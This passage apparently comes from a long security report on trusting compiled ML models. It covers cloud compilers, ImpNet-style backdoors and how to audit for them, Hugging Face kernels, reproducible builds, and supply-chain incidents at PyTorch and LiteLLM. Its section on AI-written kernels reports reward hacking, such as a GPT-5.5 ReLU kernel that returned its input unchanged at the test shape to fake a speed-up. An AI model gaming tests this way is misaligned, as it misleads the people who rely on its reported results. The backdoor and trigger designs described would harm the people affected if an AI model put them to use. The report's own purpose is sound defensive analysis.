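Neo is still available, but it looks neglected. In November 2026, it wasn't on AWS's *Services in Sunset*, the list of services that AWS is closing. AWS's lists from early July, reproduced in Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026), show that nine SageMaker features, not including Neo, had just entered maintenance mode, in which AWS fixes bugs but adds nothing new.

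SageMaker Neo supports only old software. AWS's *Supported Instance Types and Frameworks* lists PyTorch versions only up to 2.0 for cloud servers, and its *Supported Frameworks* lists them only up to 1.8 for phones and other edge devices. Qualcomm moved to PyTorch 2.8 in October 2025. AWS has also closed SageMaker Edge Manager, a companion product for managing models on edge devices, and *SageMaker Edge Manager end of life* suggests the open ONNX format as a replacement.

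AWS also offers compilation through a newer inference optimisation toolkit. For the most popular models, the toolkit skips the customer's compilation job and fetches precompiled files, so the customer depends on a prebuilt download despite using a compilation service.

### A provider can do more than the compiler attacker

ImpNet needed a general trigger because an attacker who tampers with a compiler writes the malicious code before seeing any victim's model. A dishonest cloud provider, or an intruder on its servers, can wait until the model arrives and design the backdoor around it.

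The trigger could then be much more robust than ImpNet's pixel pattern. A provider with the weights could, for example, retrain the model to respond to a coloured sticker and test the result on thousands of photographs before returning the file. The provider could also make sure the model's outputs on the customer's own test pictures stay the same.

A cloud provider could target a single customer by running an altered compiler on that customer's jobs and the honest one on everyone else's. This would be harder to detect than an altered compiler that thousands of people download, since any of them might notice something. A clean result for one customer, or even a clean review of the compiler's source, is therefore little evidence that the next job will be safe.

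A provider with the weights can compute adversarial examples against the original model, so it may be able to cause wrong answers without tampering with anything. The returned file would pass every possible check because it would be a faithful compilation.

ImpNet is impressive because it assumes the attacker hasn't seen the weights. A cloud compiler receives the weights, so this assumption badly understates what the provider could do. Qualcomm and AWS would risk a great deal by cheating, and a rogue employee or an intruder seems a more likely attacker than the company itself. Either could have the same access as the company.

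### Theft leaves no trace in the file

If somebody at the provider copies the model, the compiled file is unaffected, so testing the file, decompiling it or proving it equivalent to the original can't reveal the theft.

The risk of uploading a model depends on how it will be deployed. A company that ships a model inside a phone app gives a copy to everyone who installs the app, and a determined competitor can extract it. Uploading that model a few weeks before release exposes it slightly earlier. The loss would be much greater for an unreleased model, or for one that will run only inside locked equipment.

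A customer who only wants to know how fast a model runs can upload it with random weights. Most networks do the same arithmetic whatever the weights are, so the timings should be close to the real ones, although the scores will be meaningless. Swapping the real weights into the compiled file afterwards is harder, because the compiler may have merged layers or changed the precision, and the customer would have to make the same changes to the real weights.

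Compiling locally avoids the upload. Qualcomm's *Prepare ONNX models* describes how to compile and quantize a model on an Ubuntu computer with the company's software development kit (SDK). Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO object-detection models, has an export function that produces a file for Qualcomm's neural processing unit without a Qualcomm account or an upload. The customer still has to trust Qualcomm's software, but can run it on a machine without a network connection, so the software can't easily send the weights anywhere. Qualcomm also decides what the SDK will do without seeing the customer's model.

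Customers should check whether a seemingly local command uploads files. In ONNX Runtime's *How to build model assets for Snapdragon NPU devices*, one export command for a Llama model uploads files to AI Hub and downloads others, which can take several hours. Llama's weights are already public, but someone might follow the same steps with a private model.

### The vendor's accuracy check

Qualcomm recommends comparing the compiled model with the original before deployment. In its example, the customer runs a picture of a cup through the compiled model on a hosted phone and through the original in PyTorch. The five most likely classes come out in the same order:

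| Class | Compiled model on the hosted phone | Original in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Coffee mug | 16.4% | 16.1% |
| Espresso | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Soup bowl | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Mixing bowl | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Qualcomm concludes that the model "did not suffer from a correctness regression", which is a lot to conclude from one picture. It does go on to suggest using several pictures and a summary measure such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one picture, this is

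KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the original model's probability for class i and qᵢ is the compiled model's. If the two agree exactly, the result is zero. For the cup, it is about 0.0001, treating all the classes outside the top five as one.

An average KL divergence can hide a rare but serious fault. Suppose the original model is 90% sure that a picture shows a cat and the compiled one gives "cat" only 0.01%. The KL divergence for that picture is about 8. Averaged over 10,000 pictures, it adds only 0.0008, which could easily pass for rounding error. The customer should check the largest value as well as the average.

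This check would catch mistakes such as a badly quantized layer, an unsupported operation that the compiler translated wrongly, or colour channels in the wrong order.

Comparing the phone's scores with a reference run on the customer's computer gives no protection against a provider who cheats, because the provider controls the phone, the file on the phone and the scores that come back. The provider could test an honest compilation and then let the customer download a different file. It could also run the original model on a server and add a little noise to the scores. Uploading more test pictures wouldn't help, and would show the provider which answers to leave unchanged.

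### Repeating the check on the customer's own phone

The customer can close this gap by testing the downloaded file on hardware that they control:

1. Before uploading anything, set aside a test set that never goes to the provider.
2. Download the compiled model, record its cryptographic hash, and install that exact file on a phone of the type that customers will use.
3. Use the same runtime version and settings as the finished app. Workbench changes some defaults. For example, it turns on an option that allows less precise 16-bit arithmetic.
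4. Run the test set through the phone and through the original model on a trusted computer.
5. Investigate every difference too large for the change in precision to explain.

The tolerance matters most in the last step. A tolerance of a millionth was enough for the classifiers that Chen and colleagues compiled for CPUs and GPUs. Here it would raise an alarm for almost every picture, since one probability in Qualcomm's cup example moved by 0.003. But a loose tolerance could hide real damage.

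A sensible way to choose is to measure the effect of lower precision separately. The customer can convert the model to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers with a tool from another source, run it on their own computer, and see how much the probabilities change. Suppose none changes by more than 0.005. If the model on the phone then predicts a different class for a picture where the original model's top two probabilities were more than 0.01 apart, ordinary rounding is an unlikely explanation.

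Sending a few of the pictures to the hosted phone afterwards is also worthwhile. If the results from the hosted phone match the original model's and those from the customer's phone don't, the most likely cause is a difference in settings, but the provider could also have tested one file and delivered another.

Even a perfect result leaves the secret trigger untested, for the same reasons as with ImpNet. A malicious file could also behave well until a certain date, or only on certain phones, if its code can read the clock or the phone's identity. Comparing a sample of live requests with the original model would normally help with both problems. This is easy on a company's own server but harder on phones, where the pictures may be private and often never leave the device. The company could ask volunteers for permission, or have its own staff use the app every day and record what the model sees.

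### Choosing a format that can be inspected

The customer's choice of output format decides how much of the compiled model they can read. Workbench offers several.

A *context binary* is a file that Qualcomm has already compiled for a particular chip. It loads fastest but is the hardest to inspect. A *deep learning container*, or DLC, describes the network without tying it to one chip, and Qualcomm's software on the phone finishes compiling it. TensorFlow Lite and ONNX files also leave the final compilation to the phone, but these formats are widely used, so many non-Qualcomm tools can open them.

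| Format | Where the final compilation happens | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Context binary | At Qualcomm | Very little without Qualcomm's tools |
| Precompiled QNN ONNX | At Qualcomm | The ONNX wrapper, but not the context binary inside it |
| DLC | On the phone | The graph, mainly through Qualcomm's tools |
| TensorFlow Lite | On the phone | The graph and weights, with independent tools |
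| ONNX | On the phone | The graph and weights, with independent tools |
| Neo's output | At AWS | A model definition and weights, plus machine code for the operations |

A familiar file extension doesn't guarantee that a customer can inspect the file, as the precompiled ONNX format shows. Workbench can also display DLC files as diagrams, but the provider generates those diagrams, so a customer who suspects the provider shouldn't rely on them.

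Neo's output falls in between. AWS's *Model performance optimization with SageMaker Neo* says the compiler writes the operations to a shared library and saves the model definition and parameters in separate files. A hidden branch would have to be in the definition or in one of the library's functions. A shared library is also native code that runs with all the app's permissions. Workbench stopped producing model libraries of this kind in February 2026. TensorFlow Lite and ONNX files mostly contain data for a separate runtime to interpret, which gives an attacker less freedom unless the runtime has a security flaw.

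Some checks are quick if the graph is readable. In an ordinary image classifier, only the first layer reads the picture. ImpNet's detector needs the picture too, so a second operation that reads the input is worth investigating. This test would miss a detector that an attacker had moved behind the first layer. A thorough inspection has to match every operation to one in the original graph or to a known step of the conversion. The customer can't expect the two graphs to be identical, because Qualcomm adds hardware-compatibility fixes to the ONNX files that Workbench produces.

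The weights also need checking, because a provider who has them can add a backdoor without adding an operation. If the compiler has only merged layers, the customer can repeat the calculation and compare the numbers. Quantization makes this harder, because some methods deliberately round individual weights away from the nearest value to reduce the overall error. A weight of 0.27 stored as 0.2 instead of 0.3 is therefore not necessarily a sign of tampering. The customer would need to run the same method themselves, or quantize the model before uploading it, which Workbench allows.

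A customer can choose a readable format without making the model slow to load. They can download an ONNX file, inspect it, and have their own copy of ONNX Runtime create and save the context binary, so the cloud service never handles the binary that the app loads. ONNX Runtime's *QNN Execution Provider* describes the component that builds Qualcomm's version of the graph and can cache the compiled result.

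Whichever route the customer takes, Qualcomm's software still performs the last step. A malicious version of that software could add a branch on the phone after the customer has inspected the file. But many developers use the same library, so an attacker who alters it can no longer single out one customer and is more likely to be discovered.

### Reading a compiled network

Sometimes the customer has only machine code. In 2022, Clifford and colleagues judged that finding ImpNet's branch in machine code was intractable in general. Later research on stealing models has made that judgement look less certain, because thieves and auditors both want to turn a compiled file back into a readable network.

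Liu and colleagues' *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (USENIX Security 2023) presents BTD, a tool that recovers models from programs that TVM and two other compilers produce for ordinary PC processors. BTD uses machine learning to recognise which operation each function performs, such as a convolution or a ReLU. It then runs the program to see how data passes between functions, and analyses the calculations symbolically to recover the dimensions and weights. Liu and colleagues recovered image classifiers with millions of parameters and recompiled them into programs that behaved the same way. They also showed that the recovered models make adversarial examples easier to construct.

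For an auditor, this means compilation doesn't destroy a network's structure. An owner who still has the original has an easier job than Liu and colleagues' thief, because they know which layers to expect and can concentrate on whatever those layers don't account for.

A decompiler built to steal models can miss backdoors. BTD looks for standard operations, and ImpNet's trigger detector isn't one. BTD might flag the extra function as unknown, which would be ideal, or mistake it for an ordinary operation. Even if the recovered network gives the same answers on test pictures when recompiled, the original could still contain a hidden branch that was lost in decompilation. BTD also handles only PC processors, so it can't decompile a context binary for Qualcomm's NPU.

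Protection against theft makes auditing harder. *FlatD* (2025) describes a defence that hides the order in which a compiled network's blocks of code run. It uses control-flow flattening, which rearranges the blocks around a central dispatcher that chooses the next one while the program is running. The aim is to stop tools like BTD from reconstructing the network. A provider could offer such protection for good reasons, but it would also give a dishonest provider an excuse for returning a file that nobody can read. Asking for an unprotected copy helps only if the customer can show that the protected one does the same thing.

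AI agents can now do some of this reading. In February 2026, the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a benchmark in which AI agents use Ghidra and similar tools to look for backdoors that experts planted in compiled programs. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. Many models also reported backdoors in clean programs.

That is a poor result for a security scanner. Suppose an agent finds half of all backdoors and wrongly flags one clean file in five. If one of 1,000 compiled models contained a backdoor, the agent would raise about 200 false alarms and have an even chance of missing the backdoor.

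False alarms are less of a problem for an owner who has the original model. The agent can identify a function and an input that would activate it, and the owner can run that input through both versions. The agent can't supply such an input if the function checks a digital signature, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, but the owner could still use a debugger to force the check to succeed and see whether the output changes.

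BinaryAudit is also an imperfect guide to compiled networks. It uses conventional programs such as web servers, where the agent has to guess what the software is supposed to do. A compiled image classifier should contain little besides repetitive arithmetic, and the original model specifies that arithmetic exactly. But optimised numerical code is hard to read, and Ghidra supports ordinary processors much better than specialised NPUs. Newer models have replaced the ones Quesma tested, so 49% is probably too low for today's best agents. A more relevant experiment would give an agent the original model along with a compiled file and measure how often it finds a branch like ImpNet's.

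The 2022 judgement no longer holds for files with a readable graph, if it ever did, because an owner can account for every operation with ordinary tools. For machine code on a common processor, "intractable" is too strong when the owner has the original model, although an agent that finds nothing hasn't proved that the file is clean. The judgement is most convincing for protected code and context binaries, where the auditor may not even have a reliable way to translate the instructions. Customers can often avoid those formats, which is an easier defence than learning to decompile them.

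## Downloading prebuilt GPU code: Hugging Face Kernels and reproducible builds

Owners who compile their own models may still download some of the GPU code prebuilt. Hugging Face offers compiled GPU kernels that any Python program can fetch. Its *Why kernels?* notes that building a kernel locally can take hours and that a PyTorch update can make the result unusable. Downloading a kernel avoids that work, but the owner then has to trust whoever compiled it.

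### How a kernel gets into the process

A program can load a kernel with one line of Python, such as `get_kernel("kernels-community/activation", version=1)`. According to Hugging Face's *Kernels API Reference*, this function downloads the kernel to a local cache if it isn't already there, then loads it. The kernel's repository holds separate builds for different PyTorch and CUDA versions, processors and operating systems, and the function picks one that fits the machine. Each build contains Python code, which runs as soon as the program imports it, and usually a native module with machine code for the CPU and the GPU.

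Like any compiled artefact, the kernel runs with the rights of the process that loads it. A ReLU kernel needs only an array of numbers, but it can read anything else the process can, which may include the model's weights, the owner's access tokens or customers' requests. A malicious publisher who wants the weights therefore doesn't need anything as elaborate as ImpNet. Secretly changing the model's answers takes more work, because a kernel in the middle of a network receives intermediate values instead of the original picture. It would have to detect the trigger in those values or access other parts of the process's memory.

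Hugging Face's *Kernel requirements* describes each version of a kernel as a branch of the repository, to which the maintainers can add new builds. A new server that runs the same line of Python next month may therefore get a different binary. An owner can prevent this by specifying a commit instead of a version number, or by using a lock file.

### What each safeguard stops

Hugging Face's July 2026 post *🤗 Kernels* describes most of the project's defences. The project's build tool uses Nix, which builds a program from an explicit list of inputs. A lock file fixes the versions of the compiler, PyTorch and everything else the build needs, and a sandbox hides the rest of the machine. This prevents a build from picking up an altered library that an attacker has left on the machine. It doesn't stop someone who controls the whole machine, since they can turn off the sandbox or replace the finished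 file. It also doesn't protect against malicious code in the kernel's source or in one of the listed tools, because Nix uses them as given.

The build tool also writes the identifier of the source commit into the kernel, so an auditor knows which source to read. This helps with honest mistakes, such as a publisher building from an old copy of the code. It doesn't stop attackers, who can write any identifier into a false binary.

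By default, the library loads kernels only from a list of trusted publishers, and people must get Hugging Face's permission to publish kernels. These restrictions stop a stranger from attacking users by uploading a malicious kernel under a plausible name, unless the stranger persuades a victim to set `trust_remote_code=True`, which skips the publisher check. They don't protect against a trusted publisher who turns malicious or loses control of their account.

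Code signing helps protect users when a publisher's account is stolen. A long-lived signing key would also be worth stealing, so Hugging Face uses Sigstore, a signing service whose keys work only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, for models, that the service issues a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of a developer or an automated workflow. For kernels, the signature must come from an approved GitHub workflow, so an attacker who has only the publisher's Hugging Face password can't produce one. Signing doesn't stop an attacker who gets malicious code into the GitHub repository, because the workflow will build and sign that code like any other release.

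In July, the library did not check signatures when it loaded a kernel, so signing protected owners only if they ran a separate command before calling `get_kernel`. The sample output in Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature* shows a ReLU kernel passing and an attention kernel failing because it has no signature. The command has an option to skip unsigned kernels, since many older builds predate signing. Using it is risky because an attacker who replaces a kernel can leave the replacement unsigned. The command also takes a version number, so a new build could arrive between the check and the download.

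It is unclear whether the library now checks signatures when it loads a kernel. PyPI's *kernels* page lists version 0.18.3 of the library, which PyPI verified on 12 November 2026, but has no release notes. PyPI's verification covers the library, not the kernels it downloads. An owner can test for the check by loading a kernel known to be unsigned on a machine that holds nothing valuable. If the kernel loads without an error, the library isn't enforcing signatures.

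Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes a way to check signatures at load time for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. A bad signature raises an error, which usually aborts the run. The method can't sign kernels while Triton is compiling them just in time, so the owner has to generate them beforehand, for example in a small trial run.

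The last safeguard is a rule in Hugging Face's *Security* that maintainers should never merge a contribution containing a `build` directory, because the binaries might be malicious even if the source looks fine. Maintainers should ask for only the source and build it on their own machines. This stops a contributor from slipping in an altered binary with a harmless improvement. A contributor can still hide malicious code in the source, so Hugging Face also asks maintainers to review every changed line, even from people they trust.

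The rule works only if maintainers follow it, and newer software may make that harder. An unofficial mirror of Hugging Face's *Build with Nix*, from around version 0.16.1, describes an upload option that lets outsiders propose finished builds for a kernel. If the option works as described, maintainers will receive more of the contributions they are supposed to refuse.

### Rebuild, hash and compare

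A reproducible build gives the same file, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it from the same source with the same tools. An owner who wants to check a downloaded kernel could proceed as follows:

1. Download the build for one platform and note which source commit it claims to come from.
2. Fetch that commit, including the lock file that names the tools.
3. Build it with the Nix sandbox turned on, using a machine that the publisher doesn't control.
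4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the downloaded module and of the rebuilt one.
5. Compare the two hashes.

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The chance that two different files produce the same number by accident is about 1 in 10^77, so if the hashes agree, the owner can treat the files as identical.

If the hashes differ, the publisher may still be honest. *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes compiling the same CUDA file twice and getting different hashes. The compiler had put a changing number in the name of an internal variable, 37308 the first time and 37378 the second. An auditor can find such differences with a comparison tool, but has to explain all of them, since a real change could be hidden among the harmless ones.

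Nix controls what goes into a build, but it can't make every compiler behave identically each time. Hugging Face's claim in *Why Nix?* that the same inputs always produce identical outputs with Nix is therefore too strong. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that 69% to 91% of Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 were reproducible bit for bit. Build dates written into the files caused about 15% of the failures.

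Hugging Face's security guide describes full reproducibility as a goal the company is working toward. *Why kernels?* promises a reproducible build environment and build steps, but not identical files. Owners should therefore test each kernel they depend on instead of assuming that a rebuild will match.

A match shows only that the published binary is what these build tools produce from this source. If the source contains a hidden branch, or if one of the tools adds one, as ImpNet's altered compiler does, the published and rebuilt binaries will both contain it. The check does detect tampering by an attacker who alters the file after an honest build, or who publishes clean source next to a binary made from something else.

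Most owners won't rebuild anything themselves, but they can rely on others who do. kpcyrd (2025), in *rebuilderd v0.25.0*, describes software with which independent rebuilders sign their results. A user might choose three rebuilders and accept a package if two of them confirm it. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a bad package, independently of the others. At least two would then do so with a probability of

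3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The rebuilders are not independent if they all download the same compiler. Nix users usually fetch prebuilt tools from a central cache. *Lila* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring reproducibility, describes this cache as holding everything that the Nix project's build platform produces. Hugging Face's *Build with Nix* recommends adding the company's cache to avoid lengthy rebuilds. An altered compiler in either cache could make every rebuilder who downloads it confirm the same malicious kernel. Rebuilders can avoid this by compiling the tools from source, but they can't do that with NVIDIA's closed-source tools.

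An owner could also use this check on a whole compiled model, but autotuning complicates the comparison. It chooses code by running speed trials, so two compilations can produce different code even if nobody has tampered with either. According to OpenXLA, the project that develops XLA, users can save the choices from one compilation and reuse them in later ones, or turn autotuning off, which may make the model slower.

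### Checking the compiler's own binary

Rebuilding a kernel can't expose an alteration that exists only in the compiler's binary, as in Thompson's attack. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling tests that binary. The defender starts with the suspect compiler, A, and its published source, S. Compiling S with A is supposed to reproduce A. The defender also needs a second compiler, T, for the language S is written in.

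1. Compile S with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, the build is not reproducible or A didn't come from S.
2. Compile S with T and call the result X. Its machine code will look different from A's, because T translates programs in its own way, but X should do the same job as an honest A.
3. Compile S with X and call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

Two compilers that behave the same way produce the same output, even if their own machine code differs. If A has not been tampered with, A and X are two builds of the same program, so they compile S into the same file and Y equals A. If A contains Thompson's trick, it still passes the first step, because it copies the trick into its successor. But T doesn't contain the trick, so neither X nor Y does, and the comparison in step 4 fails.

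The method works only if T compiles S correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden code. T can have other faults, even malicious ones, as long as they don't affect this compilation. T can also be proprietary, as when Wheeler used Intel's compiler to check GCC. A defender who doubts T can repeat the test with other compilers. To go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt them all in the same way.

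The compilations must also be deterministic and use the same settings and libraries, and S must not rely on behaviour that the language leaves open. A failure of one of these conditions usually causes a false alarm. A false match is more likely to come from the machine that runs the test, since a compromised operating system or comparison program can report whatever the attacker wants. Somebody still has to read S even if the match is genuine.

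### When the GPU compiler is closed

An owner can use the open-source compiler Clang to turn CUDA code into PTX, but has no comparable replacement for ptxas, NVIDIA's closed compiler that turns PTX into machine code. PTX is the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA publicly documents (Vu and Tan, 2026, *RACER*), so anyone writing a replacement would have to work out the machine code themselves.

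Diverse double-compiling doesn't need that rival, because ptxas itself runs on a CPU, even though it produces GPU code. Checking its binary would require its source code and a trustworthy compiler for the language it was written in, presumably C or C++. Several such compilers exist, but outsiders don't have the source code.

NVIDIA could do the check itself or let an auditor do it under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would apply diverse double-compiling to the C++ compiler, use that compiler to rebuild ptxas, and compare the result with the released file. A match would show the auditor that the released file was built from the source they had read, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

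A rival to ptxas would be useful in a different way, because an owner could compile the same PTX with both programs. The two files would differ even if neither compiler inserted malicious code, so the owner would have to compare how the files behave instead of their hashes. Ordinary tests would miss malicious behavior that only a secret trigger activates. Owners of AMD chips can already try the whole procedure on AMD's open-source compiler.

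### Kernels written by AI agents

Even with these checks, reviewers still need to read a kernel's source, and AI agents are producing far more of it. Hugging Face now supports agents that write a kernel, build it, measure its speed and try again, and gives them instructions for particular chips. *RESOLVE* (2026) notes that agents produce candidate kernels far faster than people can review them. If an agent wrote fifty 300-line kernels a day and a careful reviewer read 300 lines an hour, reviewing one day's output would take 50 hours.

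Automatic tests are not a safe replacement for the reviewer, because AI-written kernels have passed such tests while computing the wrong thing. Many of the known cases come from KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write faster versions of PyTorch operations. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found two such kernels in their own results. Both were for softmax, which turns each row of a table into probabilities that add up to 1. Each row had 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry was about 0.0000025. The test accepted any error up to 0.01, so even a table of zeros would have passed.

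One kernel applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384. It appeared to be 1.74 times as fast as the baseline, and the team considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast. The team investigated it because that speed was physically impossible. Agarwal and colleagues now measure the relative error, ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖, where y is the correct output and ŷ is the kernel's. A table of zeros has a relative error of 1, far above their limit of 0.02. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would also have caught both kernels.

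*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the same shape as the test data, and otherwise computed ReLU properly. The test data contained no negative numbers, so the answers were correct and the kernel scored a 374-fold speed-up. Reversing the sign of the test data exposed the shortcut, which testing other shapes would have missed. Even after adding hidden tests of this kind, the team found four more cheating kernels among 453 that had passed and ran faster than PyTorch.

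Earlier tests had cruder flaws. *Kevin* (2025) describes a test that gave the kernel the same memory that the reference version had just filled with correct answers, so a kernel could compute only part of the output and still pass. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that researchers re-examined the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from Sakana AI, and found kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding the affected tasks lowered the average speed-up from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

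Although nobody planted these faults to attack users, the ReLU kernel is structured like a backdoor because it misbehaves only when a certain condition is met. A malicious contributor could disguise a deliberate backdoor as a clumsy AI shortcut, and a reviewer who sees such shortcuts every day may be less suspicious of it.

Tests also miss faults in kernels that are already in use. Vu and Tan examined 2,408 kernels from 41 projects, without separating AI-written ones from the rest, and found 82 bugs. They estimate that even an ideal tester comparing outputs could have found only 47. In one bug, a normalisation kernel stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε a tiny constant, and later had to recover v. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel added ε instead of subtracting it. This gave v + 2ε, an error usually small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

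Their tool, RACER, avoids this problem by running a kernel on symbols instead of numbers. Each output becomes a formula, and the tool checks whether that formula equals the reference version's for every possible input. It would reject the ReLU shortcut at the tested shape, because x and max(x, 0) differ for negative x. It could reject a branch with a secret trigger for the same reason. However, it sometimes returns "unknown", and a check at one shape doesn't cover the others.

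Such a tool could do much of the work of reviewing the arithmetic, but a downloaded kernel contains more than arithmetic. RACER reads PTX, while the sample metadata in *Kernel requirements* describes a kernel with machine code for eight GPU architectures and PTX for only one. For the other seven, the owner would have to generate the PTX from the source and trust ptxas to compile it correctly. *RESOLVE* tries to solve a similar problem by testing whether the optimised binary and a simpler version give identical bits, then proving the simpler version correct, but the tests could miss a secret trigger. Neither method checks the kernel's Python and CPU code, where an attacker who wanted to steal the owner's files would probably put the code to do it.

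## Break-ins at the build systems of machine-learning software

An intruder who controls the machine that builds a compiler can alter the compiler after reviewers have read its source. Several people have gained, or nearly gained, control of machines that build machine-learning software. The publicly known intruders among them used their access to steal passwords and access keys.

### A false copy of Triton

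The closest known case to a compiler attack happened in December 2022. PyTorch's compiler writes much of its GPU code in Triton, and PyTorch's nightly test builds required torchtriton, a package containing the Triton compiler. PyTorch hosted this package on its own server, but somebody uploaded another package with the same name to PyPI, the public index from which Python's installer, pip, fetches most software. Pip installed the PyPI version instead. According to PyTorch, people who used pip to install the nightly Linux build between 25 and 30 December received the false copy. The stable version was unaffected.

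The uploader didn't have to break into anything, and gained no access to PyTorch's own systems. The false package could run its code only if a victim's program imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then collected environment variables (which often contain access keys), SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as lookups of internet addresses. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. A 100-kilobyte file can hold only 25,000 weights at 32 bits each, so the program would have missed almost any trained model.

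PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December but didn't say in its statement who noticed it or how. It renamed the dependency and registered a harmless package on PyPI to reserve the new name. The uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to the security company Wiz (2022).

For about five days, a stranger distributed a compiler package to PyTorch users and could have changed the code that the compiler generated. Such a change would have been harder to find than the data theft. The stolen data went out through a separate program inside the package, and PyTorch published a one-line command that looked for that file. If the uploader had altered Triton's existing compiled library instead, there would have been no extra file to find.

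### Two researchers with PyTorch's release keys

In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan got into PyTorch's build system, as SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* describes. PyTorch tested proposed changes on its own machines, and anyone who had already contributed a change could start a test without approval. PyTorch also reused the machines between tests, so the researchers could remain on one after their test had finished.

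There they collected keys to PyTorch's accounts on GitHub and AWS. The keys would have let them publish malicious PyTorch releases on both services and possibly change the main source code. One set gave access to more than 93 repositories. An attacker with these keys could have altered TorchInductor, PyTorch's default compiler, for everyone who installed the next release.

Nobody caught the researchers, who reported the problem in August 2023 to Meta, where PyTorch originated. Two months later Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated, and it eventually paid them $5,000. They published their account in January 2024. The recommended fixes were to use a fresh, isolated machine for every test and to require approval for all outside contributions.

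SecurityWeek doesn't report how long they had access, but Khan had used the same weakness against GitHub that July and kept access for five days. Khan's target was the repository from which GitHub makes the standard disk images for its build machines, which a very large number of projects use to build their software. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, Khan describes deleting the logs of the tests used to break in. GitHub did not detect the intrusion until Khan reported it.

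Khan thought a malicious change to the images would probably have gone unnoticed, but couldn't tell whether another barrier would have stopped it. If the change had succeeded, an altered compiler on an image could have tampered with projects whose source and build instructions were clean, and signing the results wouldn't have exposed the tampering.

### LiteLLM's two malicious releases

LiteLLM is a popular program that sends requests to many language-model services through one interface. It isn't a compiler, but it often holds a company's keys to all of those services. Intruders published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

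The March attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. According to Aqua Security (2026), intruders exploited a mistake in Trivy's build settings in late February and stole an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March, but Wiz (2026) reports that the team had not replaced all the exposed credentials. On 19 March the intruders used some of those credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

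LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scan shared an environment with the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, so the malicious release of Trivy could read them. On 24 March, within five days of that release, the intruders uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The company found no malicious code in its main source.

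According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

Trend Micro describes a bug that exposed the malware by making it start endless copies of itself until the victim's machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Meanwhile, someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem, and hundreds of bots flooded it with messages.

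PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says people could download the malicious versions for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and did so more than 119,000 times. Dholakia and Jaff say the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more plausible. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. To reach 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes, people would have had to download the malicious versions alone almost 3,000 times a minute.

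LiteLLM then compared 20 earlier releases with their source and found no tampering. This comparison is fairly easy for a package that is mostly readable Python, but it needs a reproducible build for a compiler that users receive as machine code.

The October attack used LiteLLM's own release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. The company noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter an internal system and steal a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave full control of every repository.

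The intruder first submitted a normal proposal to redirect the release system to a malicious repository, but couldn't get it approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish updates faster, so the intruder could start the release with one stolen account and approve it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

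On 21 October, LiteLLM's system "built, signed and published" the malicious release, according to LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026). The company noticed about 80 minutes later. The release was available on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes, and through Docker, another way of distributing software, for almost an hour longer. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware ran whenever any Python program started. It took browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools and the kinds of keys stolen in March. It also installed a conventional backdoor that gave the intruder a way back into the machine.

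In May 2026, intruders also published a malicious version of mistralai, the package that Python programs use to call Mistral AI's models. The same campaign hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. Like LiteLLM, mistralai passes requests to models and doesn't compile the models. Of these incidents, only the torchtriton attack put a tampered compiler package on users' machines.

The next table looks at the incidents from the user's side.

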